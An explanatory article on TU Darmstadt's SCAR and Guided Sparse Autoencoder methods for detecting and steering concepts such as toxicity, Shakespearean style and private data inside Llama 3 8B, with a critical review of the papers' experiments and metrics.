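# SCAR and Guided Sparse Autoencoders: TU Darmstadt's Work on Detecting and Steering Concepts in Language Models

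## What is SCAR, and what led the Darmstadt lab to it?

SCAR (Sparse Conditioned Autoencoder) is a method for detecting a chosen concept, such as toxicity, safety or a style of writing, inside a large language model and for steering the model towards or away from it. The method adds one small network to the language model without changing the model's own parameters. Training on labelled text makes a single number in that network rise and fall with the concept. The number measures how strongly the concept is present at the current point in the text, and changing it alters what the model writes next.

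*SCAR* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and its first tests on Llama 3 8B, an openly available language model from Meta. Ruben Härle, Felix Friedrich, Manuel Brack, Björn Deiseroth, Patrick Schramowski and Kristian Kersting published the paper in November 2024 and presented it as a poster on 14 December at *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2024), a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. All six list the computer science department of the Technical University (TU) of Darmstadt as an affiliation, and Kersting heads the Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning group there. All but Brack also list Lab1141, which the university runs jointly with the Heidelberg company Aleph Alpha.

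Lab1141 was a few months old at the time. Aleph Alpha (2024) announced it on 21 August. The lab's aims included making generative AI explainable and safe, and improving the company's own products. Hütig reported in *Lab 1141 for safe and transparent GenAI* (2024) that company fellowships pay for doctoral posts in Darmstadt, and that the digits in the lab's name are the alphabet positions of the letters AA, for Aleph Alpha, and DA, for Darmstadt. Härle worked on SCAR while at Aleph Alpha, and Deiseroth lists the company as a further affiliation.

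### Activations, neurons and sparse autoencoders

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by predicting one token after another. Nearly all current models are transformers, built as a stack of similar blocks. For each token, the model carries a vector called the residual stream through the stack. The two main parts of a block are an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward module, which then transforms each token's vector separately. Each module takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back to it (*Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, 2025). After the last block, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. A token's vector at any point in this process is called an activation. SCAR operates on the activation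 that leaves the feed-forward module of a single block.

One entry of an activation (a "neuron") may respond to several unrelated concepts, so there may be no neuron that stands only for toxicity or only for Shakespearean English. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) summarises a common explanation, the superposition hypothesis: a network encodes more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. For example, two neurons could encode three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart. The first neuron's value then changes with all three concepts and the second neuron's with two of them, so an observer needs both values to identify which concept is present.

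A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo the overlap. It rewrites the activation x as a longer vector f, in which only some entries are active, and then rebuilds the activation from f:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. The function σ sets most entries to zero, for example by keeping only the k largest. The second line is the decoder, which produces the reconstruction x̂. In SCAR, the activation x has 4,096 entries and f has 24,576. Each entry of f is a latent, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. Training pushes x̂ towards x. Because only a limited number of latents can be nonzero at once, the reconstruction is more accurate when each one captures a pattern that recurs across many texts, and some of these patterns match concepts that people recognise. A latent is monosemantic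 if it represents only one concept and no other latent represents that concept.

An SAE also offers a way to steer a model. Raising one latent makes the decoder add more of that latent's column to the activation, which then passes into the rest of the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives an example with a model that answers questions about images. Raising a "pencil" latent in an SAE attached to the model's vision component changed the model's text, and forcing a latent to a negative value suppressed its concept.

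### What was missing

The pencil example works only if the SAE has a pencil latent and someone has found it. Härle and colleagues start from these two conditions. An ordinary SAE learns without concept labels, so a concept of interest, such as toxicity, may have no latent or may be spread across many that each represent part of it. After training, a person or another model still has to work out what the latents represent.

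The 2024 paper states the first of these gaps with little support. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025), the follow-up that introduced the lab's next version of the method, cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained on the same data and layer with the same architecture still tend to learn different features. A latent that appears in one training run may be absent from the next. The follow-up also explains that other groups use labelled text after training to find the latent that fits a concept, while the Darmstadt group uses the same kind of text during training to put the concept in a latent whose position it has already fixed. This step, the "conditioning" in SCAR's name, removes the need to search for the latent, but someone still has to supply the labels.

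SCAR also criticises the existing ways of controlling language models. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means further training on selected examples. Härle and colleagues object that users can get around it, that it takes a lot of computation and that it often fails on cases unlike the training examples. It also builds in fixed behaviour that can't be adjusted afterwards. More flexible methods existed, but SCAR argues that many of them slow the model down. Plug and Play Language Models, by Dathathri and others, needs a backward pass, the gradient computation normally done in training. PREADD, by Pei and others, runs the model forward more than once for each token. SCAR adds that none of these methods can detect toxic content. This is its broadest criticism, and the lab's own earlier work is a partial counterexample.

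### Earlier steering work in Darmstadt

Kersting's group had been steering models since at least 2021, by means that look quite unlike SCAR. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for a "moral direction" in BERT, a Google language model that turns text into vectors. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2022. The researchers put verbs such as steal, lie, love and help into question templates ("Should I lie?") and computed a sentence embedding for each question, that is, one vector for the whole sentence. A principal component analysis then found the direction m along which the verbs' embeddings differ most. To score any other phrase, one multiplies its embedding u by this direction:

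score = u · m

The scale runs from −1 to 1, with "kill people" at the bottom. "Killing time" scores 0.4, so the score depends on more than the verb. Across the phrases in the study, the scores correlated at 0.78 with the yes-or-no judgements of 29 students and at 0.79 with those of 234 crowdworkers. Some scores were far off, such as −0.6 for "eating meat", where the crowdworkers' answers averaged 0.8. The result also depends on the choice of verbs, which the researchers had picked as clearly positive, neutral or negative based on earlier work. With verbs drawn at random, the correlation was moderate at best.

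The group then used the score to control GPT-2, an OpenAI model that writes text. At each step, the filter appends each candidate on GPT-2's shortlist of next tokens to the text so far, scores the whole sequence with BERT and removes those that push the score below a threshold, always leaving at least five. The group tested it on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence openings for a model to continue. On openings that were already toxic, the probability of at least one toxic continuation fell from 0.71 with the filter off to 0.29 at the strictest threshold. Schramowski and colleagues also list a figure of 0.87 for GPT-2 from the benchmark's published data, but their own run is the fairer baseline. Plug and Play Language Models, tested on a tenth of the prompts, reached 0.49.

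*Revision Transformers* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) also dealt with moral judgements, but without intervening in the model's internals. The system keeps a store of corrections that users have written in plain language. It compares the sentence embedding of each question with those in the store and, if the nearest correction is similar enough, places it before the question. For example, it might add the remark that flying harms the environment to "Should I travel by plane?" If no correction is close enough, the system reports this and prompts the user for one.

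The language model, T0, needed no retraining. On a large set of moral questions, its accuracy was 0.63 alone and 0.86 with a store of 398,468 entries. A store of 29,825 entries, chosen to correct observed mistakes, did equally well, and a second round of additions raised accuracy to 0.91. The researchers simulated the feedback with labelled examples from the same dataset instead of using real users, so the results show what well-matched corrections can do but are weaker evidence about the corrections people would write.

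Later in 2022 the group turned to images. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, worked with Stable Diffusion, an open model that makes pictures from text. Such a model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps, each time estimating what part of the current picture z is noise. It makes one estimate ε(z) without any text and one with the user's prompt, and moves in the direction of the difference. Safe Latent Diffusion adds an estimate for a written list of twenty unwanted things, from hate and nudity to theft and weapons, and subtracts its pull:

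ε̄ = ε(z) + s · [ε(z, prompt) − ε(z) − γ]

γ = μ · [ε(z, unwanted) − ε(z)]

Here s sets how closely the picture follows the prompt. μ is zero for entries of the estimate where the prompt is not leading towards the unwanted content, so harmless parts of the picture should change little.

The researchers collected 4,703 prompts written by real users and generated ten images from each. Two automatic classifiers judged 39 per cent of the images inappropriate without the method, and 9 per cent with it at its strongest setting. The classifiers also wrongly flag about 9 per cent of harmless images, so few of the images still flagged may have been inappropriate. Filtering the prompts for offensive words would have done little, since only 1.5 per cent of them were toxic. Deiseroth, who was already at Aleph Alpha, co-wrote the paper, so the collaboration began well before Lab1141.

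*SEGA* (2023), by Brack and others in the group, turned this safety device into a general editing tool. The user can name any concept in words, move the image towards or away from it, and apply several edits at once. The method again compares the noise estimate for the concept with the estimate for no text, but keeps only the entries where the two differ most; 1 to 5 per cent of them are usually enough. Starting from a portrait of a king, subtracting "male" and adding "female" gives a queen. In a user study on generated faces, adding an attribute such as glasses or a beard succeeded in 95 per cent of cases on average, though the rate for baldness was only 82 per cent. When four edits were applied at once, all four succeeded in 91 per cent of images for one set of edits and 76 per cent for another.

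### How SCAR differs

The researchers themselves draw some of the links between these projects. Friedrich and colleagues build on the moral direction and read T0's unaided score of 0.63 as further evidence for it. Schramowski and colleagues present Safe Latent Diffusion as the image counterpart of the earlier work on moral norms and text, and *SEGA* names Safe Latent Diffusion as a close predecessor. Of these four earlier projects, the SCAR paper cites only *Revision Transformers*, in a general remark about the difficulties of deploying language models. Many of the same people worked on SCAR and the earlier projects, but the SCAR paper does not make the comparison below.

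| Method | Where it acts | How the user specifies the concept | Does it also detect the concept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral direction | On the shortlist of next tokens | Chosen verbs in question templates | Yes, it scores any phrase |
| Revision Transformers | On the prompt | Written corrections | No, it only reports that no correction fits |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | On the noise estimate at each step | A written list | No, the tests relied on separate classifiers |
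| SEGA | On the noise estimate at each step | A word or phrase | No |
| SCAR | On the feed-forward output of one block | Labelled texts | Yes, through one latent |

The moral direction comes closest to SCAR, since one quantity serves both to detect and to steer. SCAR is therefore right about the methods it cites, but the group had already worked on detection. The moral filter needs a second model, which processes the text again for every candidate token and evaluates the words without access to GPT-2's activations. SCAR instead measures the activations of the model that is writing the text, during the same forward pass.

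Labels are a less obvious improvement. With SEGA a user can type a new concept and try it at once, whereas SCAR needs a dataset and a training run for each. But the text-based methods depend on whatever the model already associates with the words, and *SEGA* warns that its edits inherit the model's biases. Labels let the developer decide what counts as an instance of the concept, though they also reflect the labeller's judgement. For toxicity, SCAR's labels are scores from the Perspective API, an automatic rating service from Google.

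The group's position on disentanglement seems to have shifted. *SEGA* ends by arguing that disentangling a model's internal space, so that each concept has its own place, is usually only a means to control, and that control is possible without it. In SCAR, which Brack also co-authored, the whole aim of training is to give the concept an isolated place. The two positions can be reconciled because steering needs only a direction that has the right effect on the output, while a detector that consists of one number works only if that number represents the concept.

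## How does SCAR tie a concept to one latent, and what did its experiments show?

The feed-forward output that SCAR works on comes from block 25 of Llama 3 8B. The model has 32 blocks, and AIML-TUDA, the lab's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists the same location in the settings of the released autoencoder. The encoder first turns the activation x into a vector h, with one entry for each of the 24,576 latents:

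h = W_enc x + b_enc

SCAR's version of the function σ then keeps only the 2,048 largest entries (TopK) and sets any negative ones among them to zero (ReLU). The result is the sparse vector f. At most 8.3 per cent of the latents are active for any one token, although Härle and colleagues put it at about 9 per cent. The vector is sparse only relative to its own length, since it can have up to 2,048 active entries, half the number of entries in the 4,096-entry activation.

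### Training

Training minimises two losses. The first measures how badly the decoder rebuilds the activation:

L_r = (x̂ − x)² / x²

Dividing by x² expresses the error as a fraction of the activation's size, which keeps it in a range similar to the second loss.

That second loss is the conditioning. It involves only h₀, the first entry of h, and the label y of the text, a number from 0 to 1. The sigmoid function converts h₀ into a number p between 0 and 1, and the cross-entropy then measures how badly p matches y:

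p = 1 / (1 + e^(−h₀))

L_c = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

If a text has a toxicity label of 0.9 and h₀ is 2, then p is 0.88 and the loss is about 0.33. If h₀ is −2, p is 0.12 and the loss is about 1.93, so training raises h₀. The loss for this label is lowest at h₀ = 2.2, where p is 0.9. Training moves h₀ towards −2.2 for a label of 0.1 and towards zero for a label of 0.5.

The total loss is L_r + L_c, and Härle and colleagues report testing no other weightings. The conditioning loss acts only on the encoder weights that compute h₀. Like a linear probe, these weights compute a weighted sum of the activation's entries, but the SCAR paper doesn't compare the two methods. The reconstruction loss determines the direction of the matching decoder column, which is later used for steering. Whenever h₀ is positive and among the 2,048 largest latent values, the column helps to reconstruct the activation,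 and training adjusts it to reduce the error. The column should therefore point towards whatever the activations have in common when h₀ is high. Neither loss prevents other latents from responding to the concept.

The labels belong to whole texts, but the autoencoder trains on single tokens, so every token inherits its text's label. In a text labelled 0.9, both "the" and an insult get 0.9. Härle and colleagues expect such errors to average out. If "the" occurs equally often in texts labelled 0.9 and 0.1, the best single value for p is 0.5 and h₀ settles near zero. But the activation of "the" also carries information about earlier words, so h₀ may be high for a neutral word that follows an insult. That would be useful for detecting toxic passages but less useful for identifying the offending word. The published results are averages and don't separate the two cases.

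The researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each of three concepts:

- For toxicity they used RealToxicityPrompts, on which the Darmstadt group had tested its moral filter in 2021, with Perspective API scores as continuous labels.
- For safety they used the Aegis dataset, where the label is 1 if most of five annotations call a text unsafe and 0 otherwise.
- For writing style they used lines of Shakespeare, labelled 1, and modern translations of the same lines, labelled 0.

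The researchers trained each autoencoder for 100 passes through its dataset, shuffling the tokens before each pass. They oversampled rarer labels to balance the data. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary SAE on each dataset by leaving out L_c. They did not test whether one autoencoder can hold several conditioned concepts. *Resilient Multi-Concept Steering in LLMs via Enhanced Sparse "Conditioned" Autoencoders*, a later workshop paper, extends SCAR in that direction.

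### Reading and changing the latent

To detect the concept, one reads h₀ at the current token. This takes a single row of the encoder and leaves the model's output alone. To steer, one multiplies h₀ by the steering factor α and puts the product in the place of the first latent:

f₀ = α h₀

All latents except the first pass through TopK and ReLU. The first skips both because ReLU would set negative values to zero, removing much of the range available for steering. The decoder then turns f into a new activation, which replaces the feed-forward output and enters the residual stream.

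Because the rule multiplies h₀ by α, the formula implies that a negative α pushes toxic tokens away from toxicity but harmless tokens towards it. Suppose α is −100, the strongest setting that the researchers used against toxicity. A toxic token with h₀ = 2 gets the value −200, so the decoder subtracts a large multiple of the toxicity column, while a harmless token with h₀ = −2 gets +200, so the decoder adds the same multiple.

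This is an inference from the formula, and it matters only if h₀ is negative for harmless text. The conditioning loss suggests that it often is, since every label below 0.5 pulls h₀ below zero. Härle and colleagues do not discuss the sign, and their plot does not show it because it rescales h₀ to run from 0 to 1.

The lab's released code does not follow the formula. AIML-TUDA lists TopK as the released autoencoder's activation function, and with TopK, the code applies TopK and ReLU to h₀ before multiplying by α. A negative h₀ therefore becomes zero and stays zero after the multiplication. The code also reverses the sign of α for negative values, so with α = −100, both 2 and −2 become −200. This reversal only has an effect in variants that let negative values through, such as the one that uses the JumpReLU activation function.

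| h₀ before steering with α = −100 | Published formula | Released code with TopK | Released code with JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −200 | −200 (if among the 2,048 largest) | −200 |
| −2 | +200 | 0 | −200 |

So the released autoencoder steers only where the concept latent is already positive. Someone at the lab evidently noticed the sign problem, but the published results could come from either version. In the 2025 follow-up, Härle and colleagues avoid the problem by adding to the activation instead of multiplying the latent.

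### Detection

The first detection test compares h₀ with the labels. In a good detector, the latent's value should rise steadily as the label goes from 0 to 1. For the ordinary SAE, the researchers used a decision tree to find the latent that best fits the concept. A decision tree classifies texts through a series of yes-or-no splits, each comparing one latent with a threshold. The first split uses the latent that best separates the two classes on its own. For SCAR, the researchers checked by hand that the first split used h₀.

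h₀ rose with the label on all four datasets. The fourth was ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and a chatbot, to which the researchers applied the autoencoder trained on RealToxicityPrompts. The best latent of the ordinary SAE changed only slightly with the label, and on the Shakespeare data it fell as the label rose. The small size of the change is better evidence against this latent than the reversal, which Härle and colleagues count as a failure. A latent that reliably falls when a text is Shakespearean would serve as a detector once its sign was flipped.

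The second test counts how many nodes a decision tree needs to reach an F1 score of 0.9. The F1 score combines the share of flagged texts that contain the concept with the share of texts containing the concept that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. The tree needed up to 98 per cent fewer nodes with SCAR than with the ordinary SAE. Since the plotted counts stay below 60, this means one node with SCAR where the ordinary SAE needed 50 or more. SCAR also needed far fewer nodes on ToxicChat.

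The researchers fitted and scored the trees on the same test data. This probably favours the ordinary SAE, because a tree that can choose among 24,576 latents will find some that fit by chance. A more serious objection is that SCAR's training pushes h₀ to follow the labels, which is what the test measures, while the ordinary SAE saw no labels until its training was over. The result confirms that conditioning works as intended and doesn't need many latents, but its direction was predictable. ToxicChat is the most informative of the four cases because its texts come from a different source. It is also the only one that was clearly new to the autoencoder, since Härle and colleagues write that they trained on "the entire dataset" and do not describe how they set test texts aside.

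### Steering

The steering experiments cover only toxicity. Llama 3 8B continued the openings in RealToxicityPrompts with α set to −100, −50, 50 or 100, and the Perspective API scored the continuations. Stronger settings made the model produce text unlike what it normally writes.

One of the milder examples opens with a quotation about "the stupidity of the American government" in treating Iran's Guards as a terrorist group. Without steering, the model continued with the Iranian president calling Americans "really stupid", which scored 0.82 for toxicity. With α at −100, the president made a political criticism without the insult, saying that the White House would have made "a big mistake", which scored 0.03.

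The average effect is much smaller. Härle and colleagues report relative reductions in toxicity of about 15 per cent on average and up to 30 per cent for highly toxic prompts. The mean score on RealToxicityPrompts stayed between about 0.13 and 0.17 at every setting, so a 15 per cent reduction is roughly 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. All 17 published examples have an unsteered score of at least 0.82. A text picked for its extreme score will tend to score lower when the model writes it again, with or without steering, so the examples exaggerate the effect. Many of the unsteered texts also repeat one insult until the 32-token cut-off, and in those cases steering stopped the repetition as well as removing the insult.

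Härle and colleagues compare their 15 per cent reduction with one of about 5 per cent that they cite for an earlier method, which they do not report running themselves. *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes that method, which steers a model by adding a vector that the user specifies through ordinary language. Without a test on the same model and prompts, the two percentages don't show which method works better.

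Two further checks were consistent with the main result. The researchers repeated the experiment with prompts from ToxicChat and from ETHOS, a hate-speech dataset, and also used Llama Guard, a Meta model, to classify the continuations as safe or unsafe. Toxicity and the share of unsafe texts both tended to rise with α on all three datasets. The share of unsafe texts changed little, though, staying between roughly 8 and 10 per cent on RealToxicityPrompts across the whole range of α. The researchers note that Llama Guard classifies safety, which is not quite the same as toxicity.

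The ToxicChat result also gives evidence about the sign of h₀. The continuations had a mean toxicity of only about 0.055. If harmless tokens had a negative h₀ and the experiment had followed the published formula, α = −100 should have made such mild text more toxic. The opposite trend suggests that h₀ was seldom far below zero or that the experiment used code like the released version.

### Did steering damage the model?

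Steering with the ordinary SAE lowered the model's toxicity score by making the model write nonsense. When the researchers multiplied the SAE's best toxicity latent by the same values of α, toxicity fell at every setting, including the positive ones that should have raised it, and the model's benchmark scores collapsed. The researchers read the continuations and found single characters repeated over and over, which the Perspective API rates as non-toxic.

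SCAR's benchmark scores hardly changed at any value of α. The eight benchmarks include MMLU and TriviaQA, which test knowledge, and HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending for a short passage. The stable scores are good evidence that replacing the feed-forward output with a reconstruction does little harm by itself. They are weaker evidence about steering, because benchmark questions are rarely toxic. If h₀ is negative for such text, the released code sets the latent to zero, so changing α has no effect. Testing the fluency of the steered continuations would have been more informative.

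The comparison also puts the ordinary SAE at a disadvantage. The conditioning loss keeps h₀ within a few units of zero, but nothing fixes the scale of an ordinary latent, so multiplying by 100 may change h₀ moderately and an ordinary latent enormously. Härle and colleagues chose the range of α by trial, up to the point where the text began to break down, but they do not report a separate search for the ordinary SAE. Its collapse shows that SCAR's values of α are wrong for it, but not how well it would steer at weaker ones.

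The researchers then varied the autoencoder's design, measuring toxicity at α = −100 and perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. More latents reduced toxicity slightly, but the smallest autoencoder had the lowest perplexity. Keeping about 1,000 or 2,000 latents active reduced toxicity the most, while perplexity kept falling as more were active. Attaching the autoencoder to a later block lowered perplexity and had no consistent effect on toxicity.

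All the perplexities were between about 5.3 and 5.55, a spread of less than 5 per cent, so the method does not seem to depend on one particular configuration. However, every run used Llama 3 8B, so these results do not show whether the same choices would suit another model.

### The Perspective API as label and judge

The toxicity results depend heavily on one automatic classifier, the Perspective API. Jigsaw, a Google unit, built this free service with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team, according to Jigsaw's *Research* page. They originally designed it to moderate online comments, but Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used it on language models, according to Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023).

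SCAR's autoencoder learns from Perspective's toxicity scores, including their errors. The evaluation cannot reveal those errors because the same classifier scores the steered text. ToxicChat only partly solves this problem, since the researchers added Perspective scores to its original labels. The safety and Shakespeare results don't have the problem, but they cover only detection.

In one published example, the score doesn't reflect the meaning of the text. The prompt begins a crude sexual claim about a rabbi, and the unsteered continuation scored 0.90. Steering removed the crude language but made the statement worse, turning the claim into an accusation of child abuse, presented as no joke. This continuation scored 0.10, probably because it contains no offensive words on its own.

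Researchers have little time left to repeat the experiment exactly. Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day and February 2026 as the deadline for new usage requests. The scores already stored in RealToxicityPrompts will remain usable as labels, but new continuations will need a different classifier. The autoencoder would then at least be trained and evaluated with different classifiers.

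Härle and colleagues warn that SCAR can also be used to make a model more toxic, since this requires only a positive α. They demonstrate this on the project page with the opening "The woman on the side of the street". With steering off, the model wrote about a woman outside a grocery store holding a sign that read "I'm hungry". With α at 100, the woman stood outside a strip club with a sign asking for help as a sex slave. Each text is a single random sample, so some of the difference may be due to chance. The steered text contains no insult. If steering caused the change, the latent affects the subject of a text as well as its tone.

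## How well is the concept isolated, and what did the lab change after SCAR?

SCAR's conditioning makes one latent follow the concept but doesn't stop other latents from encoding it too, and the 2024 experiments did not measure how much they did. In the 2025 follow-up, a NeurIPS spotlight paper, Härle and colleagues introduced the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS), which measures how well a concept is isolated, and a revised method, the Guided Sparse Autoencoder (G-SAE).

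### The score

FMS combines three results from decision trees that sort examples into those with the concept and those without. The starting point is a₀, the accuracy of the best single latent. The researchers then remove that latent, train a new tree and record a₁, the accuracy of the best latent that remains. If only one latent carried the concept, a₁ would fall to 0.5, the accuracy of guessing. The "local" part of the score is the size of this drop, doubled so that it runs from 0 to 1:

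local = 2 × (a₀ − a₁)

For the "global" part, the researchers put the removed latent back and let the tree grow, so that it can combine more and more latents. If the best latent already contains everything there is to know about the concept, the accuracy stays at a₀:

global = 1 − (average gain over a₀ as the tree grows)

FMS = a₀ × (local + global) / 2

With several concepts, FMS is the mean of their scores. In the paper's example, the best latent of an SAE trained without concept labels has an average accuracy of 0.75. Removing that latent lowers accuracy only slightly (local = 0.10) and adding other latents raises it (global = 0.79), so the formula gives 0.75 × (0.10 + 0.79) / 2, or 0.33. The published figure is 0.34 because it is the average of scores computed separately on three datasets.

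A useless latent scores 0.25 on this measure, where a perfect one scores 1. If no latent has anything to do with the concept, the best one has an accuracy of 0.5, removing it changes nothing (local = 0), and adding others doesn't help (global = 1). This gives 0.5 × (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.25. The ordinary SAE in the paper's main comparison averages 0.27, so the score alone doesn't show whether the concept is spread across its latents or absent from them. Its best latents have an average accuracy of 0.70, which suggests the concept is spread across several.

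The score also depends heavily on accuracy. No tree can be more than 100 per cent accurate, so global is never below a₀. Because a₁ is never much below 0.5, local is at most about 2a₀ − 1. FMS therefore lies between a₀²/2 and about a₀². The range is 0.25 to 0.49 for an accuracy of 0.70, and 0.37 to 0.74 for 0.86, G-SAE's average. A more accurate detector will usually get a higher FMS even if its concept is no more isolated.

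Härle and colleagues also tried combining the two parts with a harmonic mean, which is near zero whenever either part is. This lowers the ordinary SAE's average from 0.27 to 0.03 and G-SAE's from 0.52 to 0.38, and the useless latent gets 0. They kept the ordinary mean because the harmonic mean is very sensitive to small fluctuations near zero, and they wanted to give credit for one part when the other is weak. G-SAE scores higher with either mean, but the harmonic mean makes it clearer how poorly the ordinary SAE isolates the concept.

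FMS tests whether other latents carry the concept, but it can reveal whether the chosen latent also responds to something else only if that thing occurs in the test data. Härle and colleagues partly checked for such responses using private data such as names and addresses. G-SAE's latents stayed inactive on words without a privacy label, though the latents for given names and last names each responded weakly to the other kind of name.

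A latent for a narrower concept can also lower the score, even if it cleanly represents that concept. G-SAE's second-best toxicity latent responds only to swear words, which is enough to identify most of the toxic texts. On the Shakespeare data, the third-best latent responds to words like "shall". These latents keep the accuracy high when the main latent is removed.

Researchers disagree about what a score like FMS should measure. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* says FMS's main limitation is that it needs labels, and proposes an alternative that checks whether the inputs that activate a latent also activate the same other latents. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, an ICML 2026 paper, objects to the underlying definition of monosemanticity. It argues that a monosemantic unit must correspond to a single variable with a causal role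 in the model's computation, and that splitting the unit further must not improve the explanation. A latent could detect toxicity perfectly and score 1 on FMS without meeting either condition.

### What G-SAE changes

G-SAE keeps SCAR's size and its two equally weighted losses, but it takes its activations from the residual stream instead of the feed-forward output. It also takes them much earlier in the model, after block 3 for Shakespearean style and block 11 for everything else, compared with block 25 in SCAR.

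Active latents now pass through a sigmoid, which gives each a value between 0 and 1 that a user can read as how strongly the concept is present. The published formula applies the sigmoid after TopK has set the other latents to zero. Taken literally, this would turn those zeros into 0.5, but Härle and colleagues describe only about 9 per cent of the latents as active, so the inactive ones presumably stay at zero.

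One autoencoder can now have several conditioned latents, with the conditioning loss averaged over them. The researchers trained one on both toxicity and Shakespearean style, and another on 24 kinds of private data. The privacy labels apply to single words, which avoids SCAR's problem of giving every token the label of its whole text.

The largest change is in steering. SCAR multiplied the latent and replaced the model's activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction. G-SAE leaves the activation x in place and adds the decoder column d of each concept:

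x̂ = x + α × Σ (β × γ × d), where β = |x| / |d|

The factor β scales the column to the length of the activation, so α = −0.4 subtracts a vector 40 per cent as long as the activation. With one concept, γ is 1. With several, γ is the latent's value f when reducing the concept and 1 − f when increasing it, so the steering is stronger where there is more to correct.

The model therefore no longer runs on reconstructed activations, so reconstruction errors can't harm its output. Steering a single concept doesn't require the autoencoder once training has produced the column. G-SAE is then one of many methods that add a fixed vector to the activations, and it differs from the others in how it finds that vector.

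### Is the concept better isolated?

On all three datasets G-SAE scored higher than an ordinary SAE trained on the same data:

| Concept | Autoencoder | Best latent's accuracy | Local | Global | FMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Ordinary SAE | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Toxicity | G-SAE | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Shakespearean style | Ordinary SAE | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Shakespearean style | G-SAE | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
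| Private data (mean of 24) | Ordinary SAE | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| Private data (mean of 24) | G-SAE | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.62 |

For all 26 concepts, the most informative latent in G-SAE was the one assigned to that concept during training. The ordinary SAE needed about 41 latents on average to match the accuracy of that single latent, and over 750 for IP addresses, usernames and telephone numbers. In one example, the ordinary SAE's latents for usernames and email addresses either both activate on the username "20jey.malov" or both stay inactive, while in G-SAE only the username latent activates.

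Toxicity remains poorly isolated. A local score of 0.14 means that removing the conditioned latent lowers accuracy by only 7 percentage points, so the rest of the autoencoder still detects toxicity almost as well. Härle and colleagues suggest that toxicity is too broad for one latent and that narrower concepts, such as hate speech or profanity, would be easier to isolate.

### A stronger baseline

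The ordinary SAE in this comparison was trained on a single small dataset, in 100 passes. SAEs normally train on billions of tokens of varied text, and the paper also contains scores for one of these, under a misleading label. One table is labeled as comparing G-SAE applied "during pretraining" with G-SAE applied as fine-tuning, but the figures in its pretraining rows are identical to the appendix's figures for an SAE trained without concept labels and released by the AI research group EleutherAI. The pretraining rows therefore show scores for an unguided SAE, the same one as in the worked example above.

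This SAE scores 0.42 on toxicity, higher than G-SAE's 0.37. Its best latent is also slightly more accurate (0.79 against 0.78), although the SAE was trained without toxicity labels.

But the two autoencoders differ in more than their use of labels. The EleutherAI SAE is 32 times as wide as the activation and G-SAE six times, so a decision tree has over five times as many latents to choose from. The layer may also differ, since Härle and colleagues don't name the one they used. According to EleutherAI, only the SAE for layer 24 has finished training, and the others are early checkpoints. The result shows that the ordinary SAE in the main comparison was a weak baseline, but not that labels are useless for toxicity. Reconstruction scores also show that this SAE was weak. On a scale where 1 means that the model predicts text as well from the reconstruction as from the original activation, the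 SAEs trained on narrow data score 0.57 to 0.81 and EleutherAI's scores 0.991.

Weak training can explain less of the other gains. The EleutherAI SAE scores 0.37 on Shakespearean style, well below G-SAE, and 0.24 on private data, lower than the ordinary SAE trained on narrow data. Supplying the labels clearly helped for the 24 specific kinds of private information.

The fairest test of conditioning is a smaller experiment in which the researchers fine-tuned the EleutherAI SAE itself with the conditioning loss. Here the width, the layer and the earlier training are the same before and after:

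| Concept | FMS before | FMS after | Reconstruction before | Reconstruction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.991 | 0.976 |
| Shakespearean style | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.991 | 0.977 |
| Private data | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.991 | 0.897 |

Each score rose by 0.07 to 0.09, much less than the average rise of 0.25 in the main comparison. Fine-tuning took a few million tokens, against 8.5 billion for the original training. Härle and colleagues' conclusion that it does not compromise the SAE's general abilities is fair for toxicity and style, but on private data the shortfall from a perfect reconstruction grew from 0.9 to 10.3 per cent. A quarter of the fine-tuning kept most of the gain (a score of 0.31) and halved the shortfall to 5 per cent. The shortfall matters to anyone using the SAE's other latents, but not for steering, which no longer involves a reconstruction.

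### Does better isolation give better steering?

The researchers compared G-SAE with the ordinary SAE and four other methods. PREADD and Model Arithmetic combine the model's predictions under different prompts. ICV and DiffVec add a vector to the activations, as G-SAE does, but they compute it from a small set of labelled examples without training an autoencoder.

| Concept | No steering | PREADD | Model Arithmetic | ICV | DiffVec | Ordinary SAE | G-SAE |
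|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Shakespearean style | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
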